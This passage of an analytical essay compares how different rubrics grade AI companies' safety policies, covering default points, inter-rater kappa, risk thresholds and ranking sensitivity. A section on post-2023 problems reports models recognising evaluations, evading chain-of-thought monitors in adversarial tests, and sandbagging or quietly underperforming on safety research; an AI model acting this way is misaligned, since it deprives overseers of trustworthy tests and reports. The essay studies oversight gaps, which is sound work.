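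When a promise is not defined, a company can get credit for it despite conduct that conflicts with it. Meta earned its point for protecting children through partnerships with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child sexual abuse. Wang and colleagues noted that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but they gave the point because their rule was to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with those steps.

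The rule is consistent, and the alternative would have been difficult to apply. Encryption protects users' privacy, which the companies promised to advance in the same sentence as they promised to protect children. The White House didn't say how to weigh one promise against the other, so a scorer who subtracted points for encryption would have been settling a policy dispute. Still, a reader who sees that Meta scored a 1 on "Protect children" will probably think the score means more than having suitable partners.

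A promise can also be so easy to keep that grading it doesn't distinguish between companies. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum on safety standards because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. All 16 also got the point for reporting what their models can do, something companies have good commercial reasons to do anyway.

### A question that Anthropic apparently misread

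Vague wording usually helps companies, but it can also lower their scores. Anthropic lost most of its points in the Leverhulme review on "Data input controls and audits", apparently because it thought the government was asking only about users' data.

The UK government's wording made this mistake easy to make. The data chapter uses "input data" to mean the data used to train a model, while the chapter on misuse uses "model inputs" to mean the requests that users type. But the one-sentence summary of the data chapter mentions training data, and the government showed the companies the document before publishing it. Anthropic could have worked out what the question meant, and the other five companies apparently did.

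The chapter was worth 8 of the 84 points, so the misreading could have lowered Anthropic's score by up to 9.5 percentage points. That is more than the 7 points that separated the company from Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

### Companies that passed by default

Companies in the White House study scored highest on the pledge to watermark or otherwise identify AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92.2%. Eight of the 16 companies made no models that produce audio or images, and Wang and colleagues automatically gave each of them all four points. Those 32 points are more than half of the 59 earned on this pledge. The other eight companies averaged about 84%, so the pledge would have had the highest average even without the automatic points.

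The automatic points are logically defensible, because the watermarking promise covered content from a company's own systems, and a company with no such systems can't have broken it. This defense is weaker for the fourth indicator, working with industry peers and standards bodies, because a company can do that whatever it makes. The points also mislead anyone who reads the score as a measure of effort. Adobe built a tool for checking where content came from and started an industry coalition on the subject, yet it got the same four points as Palantir, which makes no image models.

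Palantir also received three points by default for protecting model weights, so half of its 14 points don't reflect anything it did. The table shows how some scores change when the default items are removed from both the company's points and the total available.

| Company | Published points | Points by default | Score as published | Score without default items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 of 30 | 0 | 83% | 83% |
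| Anthropic | 24 of 30 | 4 | 80% | 77% |
| Nvidia | 15 of 30 | 4 | 50% | 42% |
| Salesforce | 15 of 30 | 4 | 50% | 42% |
| Palantir | 14 of 30 | 7 | 47% | 30% |
| Adobe | 11 of 30 | 0 | 37% | 37% |

Palantir falls from well above Adobe to below it, and Anthropic ends up level with Google, which scored 77%. The Leverhulme team took the opposite approach to practices that didn't apply, and Meta lost points on measures that aren't available for open models. A company can therefore gain or lose from a criterion that doesn't apply to it, depending on who does the grading.

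### Why raw agreement overstates reliability

Two people who separately score the same company on a clearly worded criterion should usually reach the same result. The two scorers in the White House study agreed on 363 of 480 items, or 75.6%, before any discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement and attribute the 117 disagreements largely to ambiguous wording, doubts about how a pledge applied to a particular company, and differences in how much detail companies had published. The scorers were also still refining their criteria, so two people using the finished criteria would probably agree more often.

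Two people will agree fairly often by luck, just as two tossed coins land the same way about half the time. Lucky agreement is even more common when most of the answers are the same. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners looked at the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog should be used for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%. One examiner passed 58 dogs and the other passed 53, so they would have agreed on about 86% even if they had assigned those passes at random.

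Cohen's kappa, which Bommasani and colleagues used in their study of the draft AI Act, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the dogs' left eyes, this gives (0.883 − 0.858) ÷ (1 − 0.858), or 0.18. Kowalska and colleagues then altered the data so that passes and failures were about equally common, but kept the 53 agreements. Kappa rose to 0.77, although raw agreement was still 88%.

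Wang and colleagues don't report a kappa, but their final scores allow a rough estimate. They gave a 1 on 256 of the 480 items. Two scorers assigning 1s at random at that rate would agree about half the time, which makes kappa about 0.51. *Intrarater and interrater reliability of three classifications for scapular dyskinesis in athletes*, a study of shoulder-blade movement, uses a scale on which 0.51 is "moderate" agreement and "substantial" agreement starts at 0.61. Kowalska and colleagues warn that such cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

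Even 0.51 is probably too high. The answers split about evenly overall but very unevenly on many individual indicators. At least 14 companies met each of the seven easiest indicators, and no more than two met any of the five hardest. Someone who read none of the documents and gave every company a 1 on the seven easiest and a 0 on the five hardest would match the final score on 178 of those 192 items.

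Two scorers who knew only how many companies met each indicator, and otherwise guessed, would agree on about 68% of the items. If that is used as the chance agreement, kappa falls to about 0.24, which is only "fair" on the same scale. This figure is based on scores that the team settled after discussion, so the true value could be somewhat different. But it suggests that the scorers agreed much more about which promises companies usually keep than about which companies keep them, and a ranking depends on the latter.

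This doubt undermines the small gaps between companies in the study, but not the large ones. The 117 disputed items average about seven per company, while Google and Microsoft finished one item apart. No plausible amount of disagreement would put Apple, at 13%, near OpenAI, at 83%.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which proposes a way to score countries' AI rules, recommends calculating agreement between raters before they discuss their differences. It also advises against treating a small gap as meaningful until that figure is known. For scores on an ordered scale, it recommends a weighted kappa, which counts a large disagreement as worse than a small one. This advice applies here too. The Leverhulme scale of 0, 1 and 2 is ordered, so a weighted kappa would have suited it.

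The Leverhulme review gives no figure for agreement between scorers, so readers can't tell how much doubt lies behind its "maybe meets" scores. A company would get half the points whether a scorer chose that option because the company's statement was incomplete or because the government's wording was unclear.

### What the UK government did and didn't ask for

A company can also score highly because the government never asked about something important. Critics made this complaint about the UK requests within days of their publication.

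Just before the summit, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, wrote *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, which comments on the government's one-sentence summaries of the nine areas. Soares wants an indefinite halt to work on smarter-than-human AI, but he thought most of the requests were fine as far as they went. His main complaint was that some things were "glaringly missing, like independent risk assessments".

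The full guidance has more on independent scrutiny than the summaries suggest. The UK government wanted independent evaluators to test models, especially before release. It said they should have enough time, be able to train the model further, and get versions without the usual safeguards where possible. It also wanted outsiders to be able to audit training data and verify that a company was following its scaling policy.

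Those outsiders would test a model or check a procedure. Soares wanted a panel of independent actuaries to estimate how much danger each company was creating, separately from any benefits, partly to help decide whether the company should be allowed to continue. In the UK guidance, the company makes the overall risk assessment itself, and the government asks it to consider the model's potential benefits. So Soares was right that the guidance lacked independent risk assessment, though it did include independent testing.

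The Leverhulme grades have the same gap. Letting outsiders test models is worth 2 of the 84 points, and an independent estimate of the total risk is worth none, so a company could score 100% without getting one. Soares would have given all six companies an F. Matthew Gray, who contributed to the MIRI piece, pointed out that the Leverhulme reviewers had asked only whether the policies satisfied the government's requests, not whether the policies were good.

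Some of Soares's other proposals, such as monitoring AI chips and halting the development of better ones, are jobs for governments, so a grade for companies can reasonably leave them out.

Other critics thought the government was worrying about the wrong dangers. Jack Stilgoe, in *Figuring on Biggering*, argued that its approach served the AI industry's interests and played down surveillance, labour rights, misinformation and greenhouse gas emissions. In the full guidance, the government did suggest checking training data for misinformation, and said that companies could consider unemployment and environmental damage in their risk assessments. But those suggestions are in the paragraphs below the headings, so none had its own score. Scoring only the headings makes issues that the government played down even less visible.

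### Where IAPS found its numbers

The guidance also contains very few numbers. The UK government wanted testable thresholds but didn't suggest how much risk was too much. It said the criteria for accepting a risk could be quantitative or qualitative, and gave the example of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable".

Gray had a similar problem with the companies' answers. One company offered outsiders up to $15,000 for reporting a flaw and another offered up to $20,000, and Gray had no way to tell whether the difference mattered.

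IAPS had to find numbers elsewhere to judge whether Anthropic's thresholds were strict enough. It took them from a 2016 survey of "societal risk" tolerances, which limit how often an industry may have an accident that kills many people. For accidents that kill 1,000 people or more, the maximum tolerances ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive set the loosest figure in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter. The International Maritime Organization still uses the old figure for some purposes. The strictest figure applies to hazardous facilities in the Czech Republic, and IAPS acknowledged that it might be unrealistic for many of them. Regulators often also set a "broadly acceptable" level, generally 100 times lower than the maximum.

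IAPS matched these two levels to the higher tiers in Anthropic's policy. It suggested that a model should enter the fourth tier when its risk, before safeguards, reached the maximum that other industries tolerate. The threshold for the third tier would be about 100 times lower.

Anthropic provisionally set its fourth-tier threshold for misuse at the point where AI became the main source of risk in a major area, such as biological weapons. IAPS took this to mean that the risk from AI would have to equal the risk from all other sources combined. It cited an estimate that the chance of a biological weapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people, without any help from AI, is above 1% a year. On that reading, Anthropic's threshold was at least 100 times looser than the loosest figure in the survey.

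IAPS also objected to defining the threshold relative to other dangers. If the risk of a biological disaster without AI rose to 10% a year, AI could become ten times more dangerous before the fourth tier applied. Estimates of that risk also vary, so a less scrupulous company could choose a high estimate. A fixed limit avoids both problems.

The argument against relative thresholds is convincing whichever number one prefers, but the numbers are much harder to defend as a standard for AI. The strictest is a million times lower than the loosest, so a rater could pass or fail many policies by choosing the number from a different country or industry. It's also unclear whether a tolerance for one hazardous facility should apply to one model, one company or the whole industry. If ten companies each created a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the total would be about 1 in 1,000. Nobody can reliably measure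 such small probabilities for a new technology, which is partly why IAPS suggested using qualitative thresholds as well.

IAPS called its figures very tentative, and its finding that Anthropic's threshold was too loose rests on its own judgement about which industries are comparable. The UK government's authority supports the demand for testable thresholds, but not the specific limit IAPS used, which the government never set.

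Companies haven't filled this gap. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies they assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many of the companies' thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

### Credit for what companies already did

The UK government based its list partly on what companies were already doing. It also consulted research institutes and civil society groups, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Future of Life Institute, both of which later published their own rubrics or grades.

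A company can therefore earn many points for habits it already had. The six chapters on areas that many companies had already covered in their July 2023 pledges contain 25 of the 42 practices. Those practices are worth 60% of the points in the Leverhulme review. Some of them go further than the July pledges, so keeping the pledges didn't automatically earn a company all of those points. But a high score on those chapters doesn't show that the guidance changed what the company did.

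A grade can reasonably give credit for existing practices, since a safeguard is just as useful if a company introduced it before the government recommended it. But readers are mistaken if they take a high grade as proof that a company is safe enough. A list based on current practice tends to leave out measures companies don't yet take, including some that may be necessary.

The UK list avoids this in a few places. For example, the government asked companies to invite outsiders to examine their training data, which none of them was doing.

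### Problems that grew after 2023

The UK guidance still has its October 2023 wording, and some of its criteria have become less informative because companies caught up, as they did on capability scaling.

A more serious problem is that the evaluations on which the guidance heavily depends have become harder to trust. Companies use them to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities, but they work only if the model behaves during the test much as it would elsewhere. If a model can tell it is being tested, a good result may show only that it behaves well under observation.

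According to Transformer, mentions of being evaluated appeared much more often in the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, than in that of the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that this weakened its own test results.

Under the 2023 criteria, OpenAI would not lose a point for any of this. One practice is evaluating models for dangerous capabilities, and another is letting independent evaluators do so. A company that did both would get all 4 points, even if the evaluator reported that its tests had become much less informative.

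The UK government didn't mention models that behave differently during a test, though it came close in several places. It listed deception among the abilities to test for, but its examples were about a model's ability to lie to people or manipulate them. It told companies to look for "controllability issues", meaning that a model uses its abilities in ways that neither its users nor its developers want. It also acknowledged that nobody knew how reliable evaluations were. The White House's list of dangers to test for doesn't include models that recognise tests either.

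Researchers could see the gap before 2026. In March 2024, IAPS warned that future models might have an incentive to hide their abilities from evaluators, and recommended investing in ways to detect this. Stelling and colleagues list the same danger, known as sandbagging, among the reasons AI needs more forward-looking risk management than older industries.

Developers can also check a model by monitoring its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade such monitoring under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to evade its monitors, and overall the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. The UK guidance's chapter on monitoring deals with people who misuse a model, and its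 security chapter recommends watching a system's behaviour for signs of an attack. Neither chapter includes a practice on monitoring a model's reasoning.

A model that quietly does worse work on safety research than on other tasks would be even harder to catch with the 2023 criteria. In the chapter on research, the UK government asks companies to study AI's risks and share what they find, but not to check whether an AI system that helps with the research is performing as well as it can.

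A rater could stretch the phrase "controllability issues" to cover all these problems. An advantage of such vague wording is that it can cover dangers its drafters didn't foresee, but two raters could easily disagree about how far to stretch it. Clearer criteria would improve agreement but would probably need more frequent revision as they went out of date.

### What raters can do, and what it costs

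Raters can't rewrite a government's document, but they can stop its faults from disappearing into a total.

A rater could leave items that don't apply to a company out of its total, as in the last column of the table above, and list separately any criteria that reasonable people interpret differently. But companies would then be graded on different sets of items. Palantir would have 23 items and OpenAI 30, so each point would count for more in Palantir's score. Companies would also have a reason to argue that difficult criteria don't apply to them. As a partial solution, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* proposes publishing how much of the rubric each score covers and testing whether the result changes under different rules for missing data.

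Raters can sometimes avoid the problem of a vague item by splitting it into narrower ones. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), an edition of Stanford's disclosure index, proposed this for indicators that developers had misinterpreted. For indicators that most developers already satisfied, it suggested making them stricter or adding new ones. If every item is worth the same, splitting one also gives the original promise more weight in the grade. A rater can prevent this by dividing the original item's weight among the new ones.

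A rater could add questions about what the government left out, such as whether anyone outside the company has estimated the total risk, how the company checks whether its model recognised a test, and what it does if the model did. These questions would make the grade more useful, but the rater could not defend them by pointing to a government's authority or to a list fixed in advance.

The best arrangement is probably to publish two scores, one for the government's text and one for the additions. A company that rejects the additions would still have to answer for the first score. But readers and journalists like a single number, so someone will probably add the two together.

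Each grade should carry the date of the government text, the date when the rater stopped collecting evidence, and preferably a date after which nobody should cite the grade as current. Wang and colleagues gave a cut-off date, and Stelling and colleagues note that they scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. Adding these dates takes almost no effort, but they only show readers that a grade is old.

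Updating the criteria takes much more work. The Stanford team started designing new indicators for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) in January 2025, had outsiders review them in the spring, and finished scoring in December. The average score was about 41 out of 100. Because the team had redesigned the indicators, a change in the average from the previous edition could reflect either different behaviour by companies or the new indicators.

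Stelling and colleagues instead keep their method fixed so that they can track each company over time. That works until the fixed questions stop matching the main dangers. A rater who wants both comparable scores and up-to-date criteria could use the old and new criteria side by side for one edition. This would show how much of any change in a company's score came from the rubric, though it would mean scoring every company twice.

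## Do criteria written by experts give a better grade?

Experts who write their own criteria don't have to keep a government's vague wording or wait for officials to update an old document. They can also ask whether a company's precautions are good enough, not just whether the company does what officials suggested. But the experts then have to defend the standard themselves. GovAI, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have written their criteria in quite different ways.

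### GovAI's seven criteria

Alaga and colleagues start from the purpose of a safety framework, which is to keep risk at an acceptable level, and ask what would make one succeed.

| Question | Criteria | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness | Evidence that the safeguards work; safety margins; stress tests |
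| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment | Staff competence; monitoring; freedom from interference by product teams |
| Can outsiders check both? | Transparency, external scrutiny | Clear wording; stated reasons; audits of implementation |

A framework earns an A on a criterion if any further improvement would be marginal and the company's effort clearly matches the stakes. A C means the framework satisfies the core of the criterion, but the effort falls just short of what the stakes require. An F means almost every part needs work. The 21 indicators help the grader decide, but Alaga and colleagues suggest giving letters only to the seven criteria, because grading every indicator would often take too long.

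Credibility is the criterion least like anything in the UK guidance. To score well on it, a company has to explain how its framework would prevent a catastrophe and support this with evidence, ideally from experiments. Following current best practice isn't enough by itself, whereas a company could score 100% against the UK's 42 practices even if several of them didn't work.

Feasibility is an odder criterion because graders ask how difficult a company's promises are to keep, so a company that promises very little should do well. That company would do badly on credibility, but the rubric doesn't weight the criteria, and averaging the grades would let easy promises make up for weak protection.

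Alaga and colleagues saw this problem. They describe a framework that gets an F on credibility and robustness and an A on everything else, and say that it would not be praiseworthy. If an A is worth 5 points and an F nothing, that framework averages 3.6, between a B and a C. This is partly why they advise against a single overall grade. For raters who want one anyway, they sketch a formula that multiplies the scores for the three questions:

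(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

Multiplying the scores has the advantage that a zero for effectiveness makes the total zero. But the weights in this formula can't change a ranking, because together they multiply every company's result by the same number. A rater who wanted effectiveness to count for more would have to raise that score to a power instead.

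The paper proposes three ways to use the rubric. In a survey, independent experts, preferably more than 20, each grade the frameworks, and the organiser averages the results. A Delphi study adds a workshop in which the experts discuss each other's anonymised reasons and may then change their grades. The discussion can improve their judgement, but they may also move towards the most prominent expert's view instead of the best argument. In an audit, the graders see confidential documents and may interview staff. Audits cost more and depend on the company's cooperation, but Alaga and colleagues think they are especially useful for grading credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment, which are four of the seven criteria. An outsider who has only the published framework can't easily tell, for example, whether a product team could overrule the people who carry it out.

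### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues wanted something more specific than qualities such as robustness, so they wrote a checklist for each criterion. One criterion is that a company defines its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, for every type of risk. The limit could be, for example, a number of deaths for biological weapons or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks, but a qualitative description of a scenario also counts.

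Each criterion gets a score from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention the subject, to 100%, if its coverage is exemplary. A company that writes "we may consider" gets a lower score than one that writes "we will". The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. Few company policies come close to meeting one requirement in the group on analysing and evaluating risk. Under this requirement, a company should specify how strong its safeguards must measure if tests show a certain level of danger, and explain why this would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance.

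| Company | Governance | Treating risk | Identifying risk | Analysing and evaluating risk | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Cohere (lowest of 12) | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median of 12 | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
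| Best practice on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational and don't claim that companies could meet all of it today. To show what is within reach, they combined the best score that any company got on each criterion. A company that copied the best practice for every criterion would score 54% (last row), three times the median.

This is a good reply to a company that calls the standard unrealistic, at least for the first 54 points. No AI company has set a precedent for the other 46, and the argument for those rests on the comparison with industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The 54% may also be a little high, because nobody has shown that one company could adopt all the practices together.

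Governance has the widest gap between the median and the best practice. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive in charge of risk, while the median was 0%. Seven companies scored 0% for internal audits. Other high-risk industries already have such arrangements, so a company wouldn't need new science to introduce them.

The equal weights for the four groups affect the ranking. OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic on both identifying and analysing risk, and would have come first overall if governance had counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%. Without governance, G42 would have dropped from third place to fifth, behind Google DeepMind and Meta.

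### The Future of Life Institute's panel

The Future of Life Institute relies much less on checklists. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, including survey answers from five of them, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven reviewers then graded the domains they knew about, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The grading sheets contain only one line of guidance for each letter grade. For example, a C in governance means basic accountability mechanisms with "limited clarity or inconsistent application". The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averages the six domain grades.

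Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). That is a C+, just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C on the scorecard but a C+ in the text of the results, which shows how little separates the two grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs, and suggests using them to compare how companies govern themselves.

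A panel can grade subjects that officials left out. The institute has a domain on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. It says the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address this subject. No company got more than a D+ in that domain, and without it Anthropic would average about 2.9 and receive a B-. The institute also added an indicator on the military use of AI in its July 2026 edition. None of the nine chapters in the UK guidance is about military use, and a government that buys military AI would have a conflict of interest in writing criteria for it.

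Official texts still enter the index in several places. The most visible are the three indicators on voluntary government schemes.

| Company | G7 report | EU code | Seoul commitments | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Submitted | Signed | Signed, framework published | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Submitted | Signed | Signed, framework published | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Submitted | Signed | Signed, framework published | 2.01 |
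| Meta | None | Declined | Signed, framework published | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | None | No public position | Signed, no framework | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | No public position | Not signed | 0.87 |
| xAI | None | Signed one chapter | Signed, framework published | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | None | No public position | Not signed | 0.47 |
| Mistral | None | Signed | Signed, no framework | 0.33 |

Signing evidently didn't decide the overall grade. Mistral signed two of the three texts and came last, while Meta signed one and came fourth. The three indicators are among ten in their domain, so they would be worth 5% of the overall score if a reviewer weighted all ten equally.

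AIR-Bench, one of the benchmarks in the domain on current harms, tests models on risk categories taken from government regulations and company policies. So official wording affects a test of how models behave as well as the checks on what companies have signed.

The grading sheets for safety frameworks also contain official wording. For companies without a framework, the sheets quote a pledge the company had signed. Mistral had signed the Seoul text, and the three Chinese companies had signed commitments from a research institute under China's industry ministry. According to the Future of Life Institute, the signatures raised these companies' scores, though one reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic" and Mistral and DeepSeek still got an F.

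Reviewers also saw parts of the EU code next to many of the indicators. For example, the evidence on risk tolerance appeared beside the requirement that signatories set clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk. The passages were only context, but a reviewer who has just read that requirement may well grade a vague threshold more harshly. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure the effect.

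### Anthropic's four grades

| | UK guidance | White House pledges | SaferAI criteria | Future of Life Institute index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Companies' answers to the UK government, October 2023 | Companies' own publications to the end of 2024 | Safety frameworks only (Anthropic's from May 2025) | Wider public record and a survey, to June 2026 |
| Scale | 0, 1 or 2 points for each practice | 0 or 1 for each indicator | 0–100% for each criterion | Letter for each domain |
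| Anthropic | 82% | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 74% | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 75% | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 75% | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 58% | At least 60% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 48% | At least 60% | 21% | D+ |

The grades cover different years, and Anthropic rewrote its policy several times in between, so the lower grade in the third column doesn't mean the company became less than half as safe as it was in the first. By the time the Future of Life Institute's panel graded it, Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment that had helped its grade in 2023.

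The raters also graded different things. Only the institute's reviewers considered benchmark results, lawsuits and defence contracts, so they could give a company with a good framework a poor grade for its conduct.

The scales don't match either. Wang and colleagues gave full marks for sufficient evidence, while Stelling and colleagues reserved them for exemplary provisions. The highest score in SaferAI's study, 34%, would be an F on the Leverhulme team's bands.

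A fairer comparison comes from October 2023, when MIRI and a Leverhulme team (Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues) assessed the same company policies within days of each other. The Leverhulme team gave Anthropic 82%, while Nate Soares of MIRI would have given it an F. The policies were the same, so the difference comes from the standard and the people applying it.

The two assessments also differed on how far apart the companies were. Both put Anthropic near the top and Meta near the bottom. But MIRI thought OpenAI's policy was much better than Google DeepMind's, while the Leverhulme totals put OpenAI one percentage point behind. Adding up 42 equally weighted practices can hide a difference that matters a great deal to someone worried mainly about catastrophe. MIRI's view was the opinion of a couple of people who didn't use a rubric, so it doesn't prove the totals wrong.

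The choice of criteria seems to affect companies' rankings less than their grades, but the rankings still change. Anthropic beat OpenAI by about eight points on the UK text and lost to it by one indicator out of 30 on the White House pledges. Meta came last of these six companies on the UK text and third under SaferAI's criteria. By then Meta had published a framework, and Stelling and colleagues had no reason to deduct points for practices that don't suit open models.

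SaferAI's study also put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas the Future of Life Institute put Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues noticed the same disagreement with an earlier edition of the institute's index and attributed it to other raters using broader evidence than the text of a framework. That can't fully explain the 2026 result, because the institute's panel also graded Google DeepMind above Meta, with a C against a C-, in the domain on safety frameworks alone, for which the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators.

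Both companies had updated their frameworks by then, which may account for some of the change. The grading method probably matters too, so two raters can use the same indicators and still disagree about which company did better. Google DeepMind lost points with SaferAI for phrases such as "if deemed necessary", and a panelist who is free to weigh everything together may care less about wording.

### How reliable are the experts?

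Alaga and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their rubric. Qualities such as robustness are hard to measure, so graders may disagree, especially about the middle grades. Few people know enough about AI safety to grade credibly. A company can also learn from the criteria what to improve, but not how to improve it.

Graders are scarce, and the same few people keep reappearing, which makes agreement between raters less reassuring. Zach Stein-Perlman co-wrote the Leverhulme review and created AI Lab Watch, a project whose research the Future of Life Institute uses in its index. Robert Trager, one of the institute's seven reviewers, also has a post at GovAI.

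It is also hard to find out how often the experts agreed. At SaferAI, one researcher made the first scores for three of the groups and another for governance, and two colleagues then reviewed them. This review can catch mistakes, but it doesn't produce two independent scores to compare. The institute's confidential grades can't be compared either. Wang and colleagues, who worked from the White House's text, did publish their initial agreement. Graders using expert criteria could do the same, since two people can apply any rubric separately before they talk. For now, the expert grades come with less evidence of reliability than the White House scores.

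Better questions also don't solve the problem of judging companies by their documents. Stelling and colleagues point out that they assess only whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good. A company could score well for thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring auditors who aren't competent or independent. A company may also ignore what it wrote. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card.

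Experts can also leave out a question because it is hard to answer. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues had to cover it because it was in the pledges, and found that most companies had published nothing about it. Leaving out model weight protection makes the institute's grades easier to support with evidence, but readers don't see that companies are silent on an important safeguard.

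### The charge that raters choose their own standard

A company with a poor grade can say that the rater designed the test to produce that grade. Some of the three organisations are more open to this charge than others.

SaferAI took its criteria from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who is also an author of the study. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and it doesn't show that they favoured G42. But a company that writes its framework with help from people who know the criteria can be expected to do well on them, so the result is weaker evidence about G42 than it would be if SaferAI had not been involved.

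The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for answering its own survey. Another of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement, but no one in the corporate leadership of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind did. A company can reasonably think such a ban would be bad policy, so this indicator measures agreement with a political position.

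Some reviewers also have strong public views. On the Future of Life Institute's page for the index, the reviewer David Krueger calls companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". People who know a field well usually have opinions about it. Averaging seven reviewers' grades limits the influence of any one of them, but it wouldn't help if all seven leaned the same way.

SaferAI has the better defence because it published a quotation and its reasoning for every score, so a company can challenge each score individually. Stelling and colleagues also say that many of their criteria include practices that had broad support in a 2023 survey of experts. That makes the standard less dependent on their own judgement, but AI experts still set it, and neither companies nor legislators accepted it.

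News coverage can blur the difference between official and expert standards. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) covered the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, and the judgement came from the index's panel. A reader who saw only the headline might think that an international body had set the test.

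Expert criteria are better for finding out whether a company's precautions are adequate, because experts can ask about that directly and include dangers that officials missed. But they don't help a rater decide whether a company kept its word, and the company has less reason to accept the result. A rater who cares about both questions needs both kinds of criteria.

### Combining government items with expert additions

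A rater can combine government criteria and its own in one grade, as the Future of Life Institute does, or score them separately. Separate scores are safer because the ranking in a combined grade can depend on how many criteria the rater adds. Suppose a rater takes 12 items from a government text and adds some of its own, with one point for each. Company A meets all the government items and a quarter of the additions, while Company B meets three-quarters of both. Company A leads 13 to 12 if the rater adds four items, but Company B leads 15 to 14 if the rater adds eight.

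| Number of additions | Company A | Company B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 16 | A |
| 12 | 15 of 24 | 18 of 24 | B |

Neither company has changed its behaviour, so the rater decided the winner by choosing how many items to add. With separate scores, Company A gets 100% and 25% in both cases, and Company B gets 75% and 75%. Readers can decide which score they care about.

Separate scores would also have made the institute's results for Mistral easier to understand. Mistral signed more of the government texts than Meta but didn't get a better grade in any of the six domains, and a single F doesn't show this. But a government score can be crude if it only counts signatures. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and then didn't publish the framework it had promised, so a rater should give credit for what a company did after signing.

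Overlap between the two kinds of criteria is a harder problem. For example, experts and governments both want outsiders to test models. If a rater puts external testing only in the government score, the expert score covers only the remaining expert criteria, and a company could get a high expert score without any external testing. If the rater puts it in both scores, adding them together would count it twice. The second option is better, provided that the rater marks the shared items and publishes no combined total.

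SaferAI could try this without grading anything again. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble parts of the EU code, and suggest that future work could match the two. Once the matching criteria were marked, anyone could calculate a separate score for them from the 780 scores SaferAI has already published. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the code, so they would find it hard to dismiss that score as one organisation's opinion, though Meta, which declined to sign, still could.

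If a rater prints its own criteria beside a government's, readers may think officials approved both, so each set needs a clear label. Using both sets also takes more work, but only some of it requires rare expertise. Two trained researchers can independently score most of the government items and report how often they agreed. The few people who can judge whether a safeguard would prevent a catastrophe could then spend their time on that.

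## Do such grades change what companies do?

Raters hope that public grades will affect companies' reputations, so that companies compete for better grades and improve their policies and then their conduct. The organisers of the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, a long-running ranking, said they wanted companies to "race to the top of the annual ranking". *Ranking for human rights?*, a case study of that benchmark, adds that third parties increase the pressure when they use the scores in their own decisions, as an investor might.

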